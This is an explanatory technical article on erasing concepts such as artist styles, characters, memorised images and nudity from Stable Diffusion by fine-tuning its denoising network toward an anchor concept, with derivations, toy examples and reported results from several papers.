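# Concept erasure in diffusion models by fine-tuning the denoising network toward an anchor concept

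## How diffusion models predict noise and how an anchor replaces a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers train these models on huge collections of images scraped from the web, which include copyrighted art, licensed photographs and pictures of private people. The models can imitate a living artist, draw a recognisable person or produce nudity on request, and they occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly.

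Concept erasure removes one such ability from an existing model. One branch of the field does this by substitution, using further training (fine-tuning) to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until a prompt that names the unwanted concept produces what a chosen substitute would have produced. The unwanted concept is called the erased concept, and the substitute is called the anchor concept, or anchor. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) give the example of a prompt for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh, which produces an ordinary painting of olive trees after the edit.

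Researchers in this field work almost entirely on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods that change a model internally need access to its weights.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. An autoencoder consists of two networks that learn to compress and restore images. The encoder turns an image into a latent, which is a smaller grid of numbers, and the decoder turns a latent back into an image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing power. The strongest diffusion models of the time worked directly on pixels, and training one could take the equivalent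 of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Training begins by spoiling latents with noise. In the notation of Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, slightly simplified, the noisy latent at step t is

z_t = a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t²) · ε

Here z_0 is the clean latent of a training image, ε is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a_t is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. For example, when a_t is 0.8, the mixture is 0.8 times z_0 plus 0.6 times ε.

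The denoising network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded caption c, and predicts the noise that went in. This prediction, ε_θ(z_t, c, t), is the latent noise, and θ stands for the network's weights. Training lowers the average squared error

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

over many images, captions, steps and draws of noise. The error never reaches zero, because many different images could have led to the same noisy latent. The best possible prediction, as Lai and colleagues show, is the average of the noise over all those possibilities. A prompt narrows them: with "cat" as the prompt, the average runs over noisy cats and not over everything. Erasure methods exploit exactly this dependence on the prompt.

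Generation runs in the other direction, from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise, and rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the clean latent:

estimate of z_0 = (z_t − √(1 − a_t²) · ε_θ(z_t, c, t)) / a_t

The sampler moves part of the way toward this estimate, adds a little fresh noise in the standard version, and repeats. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into a picture. Changing the predicted noise for a prompt changes the picture because the clean estimate depends on that prediction. For example, suppose the latent is a single number, with z_t = 1 and a_t = 0.8. If the network predicts noise of 1, the clean estimate is (1 − 0.6 × 1)/0.8 = 0.5. If it predicts 0.6, the estimate is (1 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.8.

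Some diffusion models predict a quantity other than noise, such as a velocity along the path from noise to image. According to *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026), simple formulas convert between these quantities for a fixed noise schedule. An objective written for noise therefore has a direct counterpart in such models.

The text reaches the picture through the cross-attention layers of the denoising network. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, each position in the latent produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) produces a key vector and a value vector:

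Q = W_Q · φ(z_t),  K = W_K · τ(y),  V = W_V · τ(y)

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

φ(z_t) is the network's intermediate representation of the noisy latent, τ(y) is the encoded prompt, d is the length of the key vectors, and the three W's are matrices that the network learns. The product QKᵀ scores how well each image position matches each token. The softmax turns those scores into proportions that add up to 1, and each position then receives a blend of the tokens' values in those proportions. Keys and values depend on the encoded prompt in the simplest possible way, as a matrix times a vector. A developer can therefore alter what a word contributes to the image by changing W_K and W_V alone, and some erasure methods touch nothing else.

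Stable Diffusion also needs a prediction for no prompt at all. During training, developers drop the caption from a random share of the examples, so the same network learns to predict noise for an empty prompt, ∅. This is the unconditional prediction. Generation combines it with the prompted one, a technique that goes by the name of classifier-free guidance:

guided noise = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t)]

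When s is above 1, the formula amplifies the difference the prompt makes. If an edit leaves an error in the prediction for one prompt, guidance also multiplies that error by s. An edit that disturbs the unconditional prediction does wider harm, because that prediction is part of the guided noise for every prompt.

### Why developers edit weights

Kumari and colleagues believe creators should be able to withdraw their work at any time. Deleting a concept's images from the training set and retraining the model for each request would cost far too much, so they edit the trained model instead, which takes about five minutes per concept.

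Filters take little compute by comparison. A filter inspects the prompt before generation or the picture after it, and Stable Diffusion includes one called "SafetyChecker" that flags sexually explicit images. But a filter sits outside the network, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that steer the model during generation without changing its weights, because a developer with access to the open-source code can delete the steering.

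Developers do leave filters out. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Hugging Face, the dominant platform for sharing open AI models. On June 25, 2026, they collected the most-liked "Spaces", free demos that run in a browser, taking up to 100 for each of 14 generative tasks. They then used a language model to read the source code of the Spaces that output images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested nine models behind popular image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a person to avoid harm. Seven of the nine complied with one plain request to undress the person.

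The code audit relies on a language model's reading, which can be wrong in individual cases. The work found a stark result for filters, but neither part of it tested a model from which nudity had been erased. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present erasure as the proactive alternative, because an edit to the weights is part of the model file and so is included in every demo built on it. They also catalogue attacks that recover erased concepts with specially constructed prompts, so erasure is not necessarily permanent.

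### The general objective

Once a prompt no longer produces its own concept, it has to produce something else. The anchor settles what. Zhang and colleagues condense the approach into one optimisation problem with two parts. The alignment objective is to choose weights θ that minimise

‖ε_θ(z_t, E(x_mal), t) − ε_a‖²,  where ε_a = ε_θ′(z_t, E(x_anc), t)

and the preservation constraint requires that, for concepts the edit should leave alone,

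‖ε_θ(z_t, E(x_non), t) − ε_θ′(z_t, E(x_non), t)‖² < δ

E is the text encoder, which turns words into the vectors that the cross-attention layers use. x_mal is the erased concept, x_anc is the anchor, and x_non is a retained concept, meaning any concept whose output should not change. θ is the set of weights being edited, and θ′ is a frozen copy of the original weights. ε_a is the latent noise that the network with weights θ′ predicts for the anchor. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two predictions. δ is a tolerance, the largest change in a retained concept's latent noise, measured as a squared distance, that the developer will accept.

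In the survey's example, the erased concept is "nudity" and the anchor is "modesty". Given a noisy latent z_t, the frozen network predicts its noise with "modesty" as the prompt, and the network being edited predicts the noise in the same latent with "nudity" as the prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts the edited network's weights to bring the two predictions closer, and repeats this for other latents at other timesteps. If the predictions come to match closely across latents and timesteps, generation from "nudity" follows the path that "modesty" would have taken from the same starting noise, because the prompt affects that path only through the noise prediction.

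Before the first update, the edited and frozen networks are identical, so the preservation constraint holds perfectly. At that point, the alignment objective equals the squared difference between the original network's noise predictions for the concept and anchor prompts. All the damage to what the constraint protects comes from the updates that reduce this difference.

Zhang and colleagues sort the methods that edit a model by the place where the comparison happens: in the latent noise, in the output of the cross-attention layers, or in the text encoder's output. Among the methods that work on the latent noise, some compute their target from the model's own predictions for the erased concept and an empty prompt, and need no anchor. Their table lists three methods, all from 2023, that align the erased concept with a predefined anchor:

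- Ablating Concepts, which matches the noise predicted for a broader concept
- Degeneration-Tuning, which trains the erased concept's name on scrambled images
- Selective Amnesia, which combines substitute images with replayed samples and a penalty on weight changes

Training on substitute images doesn't compare two predictions, but there is a mathematical reason to group it with methods that do. Suppose a developer pairs the erased concept's prompt with images of the anchor and applies the ordinary noise-prediction loss. The best possible prediction is an average of the noise over the images paired with the prompt, which are now the anchor's images. If the original network had learned its own averages perfectly and had generated the images itself, the ideal solution would be exactly ε_a. Real networks and short fine-tuning runs fall short of that ideal, so the methods can give different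 results in practice.

The survey's table lists all three methods as preserving retained concepts by keeping their latent noise steady, but its text cites only Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia for that constraint. The formula also sets a hard limit, δ, whereas Kumari and colleagues, for example, add a weighted second loss, so that erasure and preservation trade off against each other. The formula is therefore best treated as a common outline. The same table lists all three methods as safe only against prompts that name the erased concept, not against adversarial prompts, which lead the model to the concept without naming it.

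Papers on concept erasure use "target" and "anchor" inconsistently. Kumari and colleagues call the erased concept the "target concept", whereas Kim and Qi use "target" for the substitute. In Kim and Qi's example, the erased concept is "Van Gogh" and the target is "Artist". The paper on AGE, a later method that searches for good substitutes, also calls the substitute the "target", while the paper on SPM, which adds small trained modules to the network, calls it the "surrogate". In some papers, including the one on SPM, "anchors" are the concepts that the edit must protect, not the substitutes.

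### A toy example of collateral damage

The preservation constraint covers retained concepts in general, but nobody can train on every prompt a user might type, so someone has to choose which concepts to preserve. The example below uses invented numbers and is small enough to check by hand.

A simplified model replaces the whole denoising network with a single output, w·e, where w = (0.9, 0.2) holds two weights and the vector e represents a concept. One row of the matrix W_V in a cross-attention layer does roughly this to a token. The erased concept is (1, 0), which gives an output of 0.9. A neighbouring concept, as close in meaning as one dog breed is to another, is (0.8, 0.6) and gives 0.84. A distant concept is (0, 1) and gives 0.2. The anchor's output is 0.4, so the edit has to lower the erased concept's output by 0.5.

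The smallest change to w that achieves this is (−0.5, 0). It lowers the neighbour's output by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, from 0.84 to 0.44, and leaves the distant concept's output unchanged. The neighbour's output falls because its vector overlaps with the erased concept's vector, and in this linear setting the drop is proportional to the overlap.

Adding a preservation constraint keeps the neighbour at 0.84, but the first weight must still fall by 0.5. That alone would lower the neighbour by 0.4, so the second weight must rise by 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 to compensate. The weights therefore change by (−0.5, 0.667), which raises the distant concept from 0.2 to 0.867, more than four times its old value.

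| Change to w | Erased concept | Neighbour | Distant concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| (−0.5, 0), the smallest change | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| (−0.5, 0.667), neighbour held fixed | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.867 |
| (−0.5, 0.176), both shifts penalised equally | 0.4 | 0.546 | 0.376 |

The weights in the last row minimise the sum of the squared shifts in the neighbour and the distant concept, which spreads the change across both. Loosening δ has a similar effect. If the neighbour may move by 0.1 (a squared distance of 0.01), the second weight needs to rise by only 0.5, and the distant concept shifts by 0.5 instead of 0.667. No setting can erase the target concept and leave both of the others unchanged, because two weights cannot satisfy three separate conditions.

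A real denoising network has far more than two weights, so it has much more room to satisfy several constraints at once. It also faces more possible prompts than any list of retained concepts can cover, and it is not linear, so damage will not follow overlap as neatly as in the two-weight example. The choice of retained concepts still determines where the damage falls. A developer who protects the neighbouring concepts and then tests only those will miss any damage elsewhere.

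The general objective uses a frozen copy of the network because editing the weights can also change the anchor's output. In the same example, suppose the anchor's vector is (0.4, 0.2). Its output is the required 0.4 under the original weights, but 0.2 after the smallest change. If the developer recomputed the target with the edited weights at every update, training would change the target as well as the erased concept's output.

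### Measuring erasure and damage

Two measures recur throughout this literature. One is the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between the vector of a generated image and the vector of a text, averaged over many images. The vectors come from CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared vector space. A low score is good for the erased concept's text, since the images should no longer resemble it, while a high score is good for a retained concept.

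A low score on the erased concept does not show what replaced it, since a picture of grey static would also score low. Kumari and colleagues therefore add a second test, CLIP accuracy, which measures whether each image is closer to the text of the erased concept or to the text of the anchor. Other papers use an image classifier and count how often it still detects the erased concept. Kim and Qi call this measure the Erasure Success Rate, although by their formula a lower rate means a more successful erasure.

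FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two whole sets of images. A network trained for image recognition, Inception, turns every image into a list of features, and the distance is

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2√(Σ_1Σ_2))

where μ_1 and μ_2 are the average features of the two sets, Σ_1 and Σ_2 are their covariances (how the features vary, separately and together), and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature the formula reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Averages of 2.0 and 2.5 with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8 would give 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Lower means closer. The reference set matters when reading a result: a comparison with real photographs measures how realistic the images are, while a comparison with the original model's output measures how far the edit has moved it.

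Researchers usually compute FID on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. Few of those captions describe anything close to the erased concept, so an edit can badly damage related concepts while barely changing FID. Kim and Qi give the example that removing Van Gogh may alter how the model paints other Impressionists, and they describe such side effects as under-studied. Detecting them requires scoring specific related concepts separately, as Kumari and colleagues do when they check other cat breeds after erasing Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes.

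## Ablating Concepts: matching the noise predicted for a broader concept

Kumari and colleagues first posted their paper in March 2023 and presented it later that year at ICCV, a computer vision conference. All of their own results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their method, the user names both the concept to erase and the anchor. The anchor should be either similar to the erased concept or a broader category that contains it, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat.

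### From image distributions to noise predictions

The derivation starts from images, not noise. After the edit, the images that the model generates for the erased concept should have the same distribution as those the original model generates for the anchor. Kumari and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = average, over samples x from P, of log(P(x) / Q(x))

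and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. A diffusion model offers no cheap way to compute the probability of a finished image, so they compare whole generation paths, from the pure noise z_T down to the clean latent z_0. Let c be a prompt with the anchor ("photo of a cat") and c* the same prompt with the erased concept ("photo of a Grumpy Cat"). As before, θ′ stands for the original weights and θ for the edited ones. The goal is to choose θ to minimise

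D( p_θ′(z_0, …, z_T | c) ‖ p_θ(z_0, …, z_T | c*) )

An appendix to the paper reduces this to a difference between two noise predictions. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation in smaller steps.

Each denoising step depends only on the current latent and the prompt, so the probability of a path is a product: the probability of the starting noise times the probability of every step after it. The starting noise has the same distribution whatever the prompt, and cancels in the ratio. The logarithm then turns the product into a sum with one term per step:

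average over anchor paths of log[ p_θ′(z_{t−1} | z_t, c) / p_θ(z_{t−1} | z_t, c*) ]

That term depends only on the latents z_t and z_{t−1}, so averaging over the rest of the path doesn't change it. The result is the KL divergence between two versions of a single denoising step, averaged over the latents z_t that occur when the original model generates the anchor concept.

A single step draws z_{t−1} from a normal distribution. The noise schedule fixes its variance, σ_t², and the network determines its mean, which is u_t · z_t − v_t · (predicted noise) for preset numbers u_t and v_t. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ_t². Both means contain the same u_t · z_t, so it drops out of the difference, leaving

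(v_t² / 2σ_t²) · ‖ε_θ′(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c*, t)‖²

Suppose the latent is a single number, v_t is 0.1 and σ_t is 0.2. If the original network predicts noise of 1.0 for "cat" and the edited one predicts 0.6 for "Grumpy Cat", the means differ by 0.04 and the divergence is 0.0016/0.08 = 0.02. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are equal.

Training picks steps at random instead of summing over all of them, and a weight w_t replaces the factor in front. The result is the alignment objective of the general form, with a reason for the squared difference: it is what the KL divergence between generation paths comes to when every step is a normal distribution with fixed variance. (The main text of the paper prints the difference without the square, but the appendix derives it with the square.)

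### Dropping the frozen network

Taken literally, the formula is expensive. Every z_t has to come from running the original model's generation process, and two large networks have to sit in memory at once. Kumari and colleagues avoid both costs. They generate a set of anchor images once, then mix noise into them with the ordinary training formula to get z_t. They also keep no frozen copy, and let the network under training supply both predictions:

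L_model = average of w_t · ‖sg[ε_θ(z_t, c, t)] − ε_θ(z_t, c*, t)‖²

Here sg means "stop gradient". The training software treats the anchor prediction as a constant when computing weight updates, so each update pulls the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" toward the prediction for "cat", never the reverse.

This shortcut assumes, as the paper states, that the model's output for the anchor stays similar during fine-tuning. The stopped gradient does not guarantee this, because without a frozen copy, an update meant for "Grumpy Cat" can also change the target. The general formula of Zhang and colleagues uses a frozen network here, but the published method does not.

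### What the regularisation term protects

To hold the anchor in place, the paper adds a second loss. The full objective is

λ · L(x, c) + L_model

where L is the ordinary noise-prediction loss on the generated anchor images x with their own prompts c. In the running example, the network keeps practising on pictures of cats labelled as cats. Kumari and colleagues explain that the erased prompt can contain the anchor, as "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat", so changing the one easily changes the other. They give λ = 1 for Grumpy Cat and for the memorised images, which suggests that the remaining tasks ran without the term.

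The two-weight model from the previous section shows what can go wrong without the loss on the anchor. The erased concept (1, 0) has an output of 0.9, and the anchor (0.4, 0.2) has an output of 0.4. With the stopped gradient alone, training lowers the first weight until both outputs are 0.067. The loss is then zero, but the anchor has lost most of its original output because lowering the first weight reduces both outputs. Adding the loss on the anchor brings both outputs to 0.4, as intended, but does so by raising the second weight from 0.2 to 1.2.

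| Training | Erased concept | Anchor | Neighbour | Distant concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| frozen copy supplies the target | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| stopped gradient | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.2 |
| stopped gradient and anchor loss | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 1.2 |

The last row has a perfect anchor and the worst damage to the distant concept. Real networks have far more than two weights, and a short training run will not drift this far. But in the example, as in the real objective, nothing refers to any concept except the erased one and the anchor. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate what the method does when they list it as preserving retained concepts. When Persian cats survive the erasure of Grumpy Cat, it is because Persian cats are similar to the anchor, cats, and because training uses small updates and stops early.

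### Two other objectives

The paper calls the loss above "model-based" and compares it with a "noise-based" variant. The variant pairs the erased concept's prompt with an anchor image, so that "photo of a Grumpy Cat" becomes the caption of a random cat, and then trains in the usual way:

L_noise = average of w_t · ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c*, t)‖²

The noise-based variant uses the noise ε added to the image as its target, instead of the model's prediction for the anchor concept. Both variants have the same ideal solution, but in practice the model-based loss converged faster and did as well or better, most visibly on Nemo, the cartoon fish. The sample images come from models trained for 100 steps with the model-based loss and 200 with the noise-based loss. Raising the learning rate to speed up the noise-based variant produced artefacts. The gap probably arises because a single draw of ε is a rough substitute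 for the average the network has to learn, while the anchor prediction is already an estimate of that average.

In *Unmasking the Veil*, Garg and Tiwari (2024) repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their own prompts. They also found that the CLIP scores for both erased concepts, Grumpy Cat and Van Gogh, fell faster with the model-based loss.

Before either of these, Kumari and colleagues tried the most obvious approach, which is to make the model worse at the erased concept. With x* for images of that concept, the baseline minimises

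max(1 − L(x*, c*), 0) + λ · ‖θ − θ′‖

The first part raises the prediction error until it reaches 1, which is the average error, per number in the latent, of a network that always predicts zero noise. The second part, with λ = 10, penalises movement away from the original weights. Any wrong prediction can produce a large error, and this objective doesn't specify which one the model should learn, whereas an anchor provides a definite target. With longer training the model produced noisy images, and the erasure also affected other concepts. After the erasure of R2D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, the model's pictures of BB8, another robot from the films, looked less like the original model's than they did with the model-based loss.

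### Grumpy Cat, step by step

The procedure for an individual character or animal, which the paper calls an instance, needs neither photographs nor the original training data.

1. ChatGPT writes 210 captions that contain the word "cat". The first 200 are for training and the last ten are for testing.
2. Stable Diffusion generates 1,000 images from the 200 captions, with 200 denoising steps each.
3. A text replacement turns "cat" into "Grumpy Cat" in every caption, which gives a matching erased prompt for each image.
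4. Fine-tuning runs for 100 steps with eight examples per step. Each example is a cat image with fresh noise, on which the network makes its predictions for both captions.

Fine-tuning takes about three minutes per 100 steps on two A6000 graphics processors, which is consistent with the paper's figure of about five minutes per concept. That figure almost certainly excludes the second step of the procedure, which generates 1,000 images at 200 steps each and so requires 200,000 runs of the denoising network. Fine-tuning uses only 800 examples.

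Kumari and colleagues found that using 200 images instead of 1,000 erased the concept about as well but degraded neighbouring concepts slightly more. Using 10,000 images gave results similar to those with 1,000, which is unsurprising if a run draws only 800 examples. Using 10 or 50 distinct captions instead of 200 slowed convergence. Replacing ChatGPT with an open-source language model changed the CLIP score for Grumpy Cat only from 0.639 to 0.651, and the average for neighbouring concepts only from 0.796 to 0.801.

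For artistic styles, the captions come from a search for texts similar to "painting", and the prompts for the erased style add "in the style of Van Gogh" or a similar phrase to the end of these captions. The anchor is therefore painting in general.

### Which weights to train

Ablating Concepts compares three choices of which weights to fine-tune. The smallest set is the text embedding, the vectors that represent words at the input to the text encoder. The second is the key and value matrices W_K and W_V in the cross-attention layers. The largest is every weight in the denoising network.

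On correctly spelled prompts, training any of the three parameter sets erased the concept about equally well, though training cross-attention was slightly worse for neighbouring concepts than training the embedding. The results differed more on misspelled prompts. The original model generates the intended concept from "Van Gough" or "Nemoo", and Kumari and colleagues report that it often still did so after the embedding was edited. Edits to the cross-attention layers mostly carried over to the misspelled names.

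The likely reason is that a misspelled name breaks into different tokens, so an edit to the original tokens' vectors can miss it. The cross-attention matrices act later, on the encoded prompt. If the encoder gives "Van Gough" nearly the same meaning as "Van Gogh", the edited matrices will affect both in nearly the same way. This would also explain the extra damage to neighbours, since other painters' names have encodings close to Van Gogh's. Editing cross-attention therefore makes the erasure more robust to misspelling but less precise. Ablating Concepts uses cross-attention for most of its later experiments.

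### Results for characters and styles

Kumari and colleagues tested 16 erasures: four instances, four styles and eight memorised images. The instances were Grumpy Cat (with "cat" as the anchor), Snoopy ("dog"), Nemo ("fish") and R2D2 ("robot"). The styles were those of Van Gogh, Salvador Dalí, Claude Monet and the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski.

To check for damage to other concepts, Ablating Concepts tests four neighbours of each erased instance. Grumpy Cat's neighbours are British Shorthair, Himalayan, Scottish Fold and Persian cats, and R2D2's are BB8, C-3PO, Wall-E and Baymax. For each style, the neighbours are the other three artists and the painter Jeremy Mann. The evaluation uses 200 images per concept, generated from ten prompts, and reports CLIP score, CLIP accuracy and KID (Kernel Inception Distance), which compares two sets of images as FID does but works better with small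 sets. Here KID compares the edited model's images with the original's, so it should be low for neighbours and high for the erased concept.

On average across the four concepts in each group, the method erased the target within the first steps of training, and the scores for neighbours changed little. It also preserved neighbours better than two techniques that steer generation without changing weights: negative prompts, which specify what the sampler should avoid, and Safe Latent Diffusion, which pushes the predicted noise away from an unwanted concept. FID on COCO captions rose from 16.35 for the original model to an average of 16.99, so everyday images remained about as realistic as before.

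CLIP scores can be misleading in these experiments. When Garg and Tiwari erased the Starbucks logo, the score hardly dropped even when the logo was visibly gone, because CLIP compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, and a picture of a coffee cup still matches a prompt about coffee. They had turned to logos after noticing that the standard procedure for instances left some logos partly intact. To fix this, they trained all the weights and stopped resizing or similarly altering the training images. This removed the logo, but the score for the anchor, "logo", also fell. They suspect that the model had begun to erase logos in general, which is the anchor drift that the shortcut assumes will not happen.

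Longer training exposes more damage. Novello and colleagues erased Grumpy Cat from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same squared-error loss but trained for 2,000 steps, 20 times as many as were used for the original sample images. They then measured CLIP accuracy on concepts that have little to do with cats. They also tried a loss based on the squared Hellinger distance, which belongs to the same family of measures as the KL divergence, the f-divergences. This loss replaces the squared error d with −exp(−d).

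| CLIP accuracy | Original model | Squared error | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grumpy Cat (erased) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Snoopy | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Wall-E | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| R2D2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Van Gogh | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Salvador Dalí | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

When Grumpy Cat was erased using the squared error, Snoopy and Wall-E lost more than a quarter of their accuracy. The Hellinger loss avoided this because it multiplies each example's gradient by exp(−d), where d measures how much the two predictions differ. An example keeps 90% of its gradient when the predictions nearly agree (d = 0.1) but only 14% when they differ a lot (d = 2), so no single example can move the weights very far. Part of the benefit comes from erasing less, since Grumpy Cat's accuracy stayed at 0.70.

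When Novello and colleagues erased Dalí, the squared-error and Hellinger losses removed him almost equally well, with accuracies of 0.07 and 0.10. Accuracy for Snoopy fell from 1.00 to 0.67 with the squared error but stayed at 1.00 with Hellinger. Accuracy for Van Gogh fell from 1.00 to 0.50 and 0.53. Hellinger's gentler updates therefore protected Snoopy but not Van Gogh, as one would expect if damage to neighbouring concepts comes from overlap in what the weights encode as well as from the size of the updates.

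### Memorised images

Erasing a memorised training image is a narrower task than erasing a character, because the model may still draw the subject. For a memorised photograph of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz, Ablating Concepts used anchor prompts such as "Picture of Anne Graham Lotz", so that the edited model would still draw her without reproducing that photograph.

Paraphrases of the caption often produce the same image, so Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write many paraphrases and sorted them by how often they produced the copy. The three that did so most often joined the original caption as erased prompts, and the ten that did so least often became the anchor prompts. They then generated 1,000 images from the anchor prompts and removed any remaining copies before training. Here they fine-tuned all the weights, which worked better than fine-tuning the smaller subsets. For most of the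 copied images, training ran for 800 steps.

Ablating Concepts counted copies using SSCD, a model for detecting copied images, and treated a generated image as a near-copy if its similarity to the memorised image was at least 0.5.

| Memorised image | Near-copies before | Near-copies after |
|---|---|---|
| *The Long Dark* (video game trailer) | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| *Captain Marvel* poster | 95.0% | 0.5% |
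| *Bloodborne* (video game) | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| New Orleans house phone case | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Van Gogh café terrace | 56.5% | 1.5% |
| Tiger portrait by Lukas Holas | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Anne Graham Lotz | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| Canvas print with the letter M | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 60.1% | 0.3% |

This is the clearest success in the paper, and the measure suits the task better than CLIP does because it compares each output with the one image that should not appear. The percentages are for the original captions, which were all used as training prompts, so erasure may work less well for other wordings. Garg and Tiwari erased a memorised image of a bitcoin and found that a sentence about the volatility of cryptocurrency investments, which never mentions bitcoin, still produced a picture of one. However, such a picture is not necessarily a copy of the memorised image, and they judged the result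 from sample images without reporting a copy rate.

### Training on images of the erased concept

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above averages over the anchor's generation paths, so it compares the network's two predictions only on partly denoised images of cats, not of Grumpy Cat. Kumari and colleagues also tested an approximation to the reverse divergence, D(Q ‖ P), which gives a loss of the same form but takes the noisy latents from images of the erased concept.

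The reverse version did marginally better on styles, most clearly for famous paintings. After the standard version erased Van Gogh, a prompt for a "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*, while the reverse version removed it. The reverse version did worse on instances, where neighbouring concepts had lower CLIP scores.

The difference in training latents may explain this. A prompt that names the painting without the painter can lead the model to latents that resemble *Starry Night*. Reverse training includes such latents and changes the network's behaviour on them, whereas standard training uses only latents from generic paintings.

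Real images can replace generated ones in this version. With ten real images each for Van Gogh and Grumpy Cat, the results were similar, though training converged more slowly for Grumpy Cat. Ablating Concepts does not use real images as its standard method because someone has to caption them by hand.

### Several concepts at once, and other anchors

To erase several concepts from one model, Kumari and colleagues combined the training sets and trained proportionally longer. They erased the four instances from one model and the four styles from another. CLIP accuracy for the erased concepts fell about as much as it did in separate models, while accuracy for neighbouring concepts held steady. The evidence for neighbouring styles is limited, because Jeremy Mann is the only artist on the paper's list of them who wasn't among the four erased.

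Novello and colleagues erased ten painters one after another, with 50 steps each, and measured the effect on three painters they had not erased. With the squared-error loss, CLIP accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.80 for Hokusai, from 0.80 to 0.50 for Dalí and from 0.90 to 0.85 for Warhol. The erasures were also incomplete, as Van Gogh still scored 0.55 and Monet 0.45. These results do not contradict the experiment that pooled the data, because sequential erasure does nothing in later rounds to preserve earlier erasures.

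The erased concept can also be a combination of concepts. Kumari and colleagues erased "kids with guns" using "kids" as the anchor, and added the ordinary training loss on images of kids and images of guns. Guns are neither the erased concept nor the anchor, so in this experiment, unlike the others, the regularisation term protects a separate retained concept. After erasure, images generated for "kids with guns" matched the text "kids" about as well as before (CLIP score 0.62, against 0.63) but matched "guns" much less well (0.52, against 0.60). Prompts for kids alone or guns alone still worked.

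Ablating Concepts tests other anchors on only one erased concept, Grumpy Cat. It replaces the anchor "cat" with "British Shorthair cat", a single breed, and with "Felidae", the biological family that includes lions and tigers. Fine-tuning toward either anchor removed Grumpy Cat, and the paper concludes that the method is robust to the choice. But both substitutes are still felines, and the paper presents the results as sample images, without scores for neighbouring concepts. Later experiments with a much wider range of anchors showed that the choice matters a good deal.

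### What the erasure leaves open

*Ablating Concepts* gives *Starry Night* as an example of an erased concept that survives under another name. Erasing "starry night painting" as well fixes this, but someone has to notice the gap first. It is unclear how common such gaps are. Garg and Tiwari tried the titles "Cafe terrace at night" and "Vase with 15 sunflowers" on a model with Van Gogh erased and did not get his style. They also could not recover R2D2 by describing a white and blue astromech droid. *Starry Night* may be unusual because so many copies of it circulate online under its title.

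The second limit Kumari and colleagues report is that erasing a concept can degrade related ones. After they erased Van Gogh, a painting of a city in the style of Monet was visibly worse than the original model's version. They call this degradation slight, and it occurs with their standard settings, not only in long runs like those of Novello and colleagues.

Ablating Concepts does not claim that its method is secure against a determined user. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the concept back in with existing techniques for teaching a model new subjects. Someone without the weights might still search for a prompt that recovers it, which the paper considers harder but does not rule out. The paper also notes that the method can be used against users, for example by making "Grumpy Cat" produce Garfield.

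The original paper has no experiment on nudity. Novello and colleagues erased it from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the squared-error loss and settings they had tuned for the task. On a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit nudity, the share of images containing it fell from 66.9% to 12.0%. On 285 adversarial prompts from an attack called Ring-A-Bell, it fell from 98.2% to 6.3%. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues rate the method as safe only against prompts that name the concept, so this result is much better than their rating would suggest. But the attack prompts were suited to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in general, and an attacker who searched for prompts against the edited model could succeed more often.

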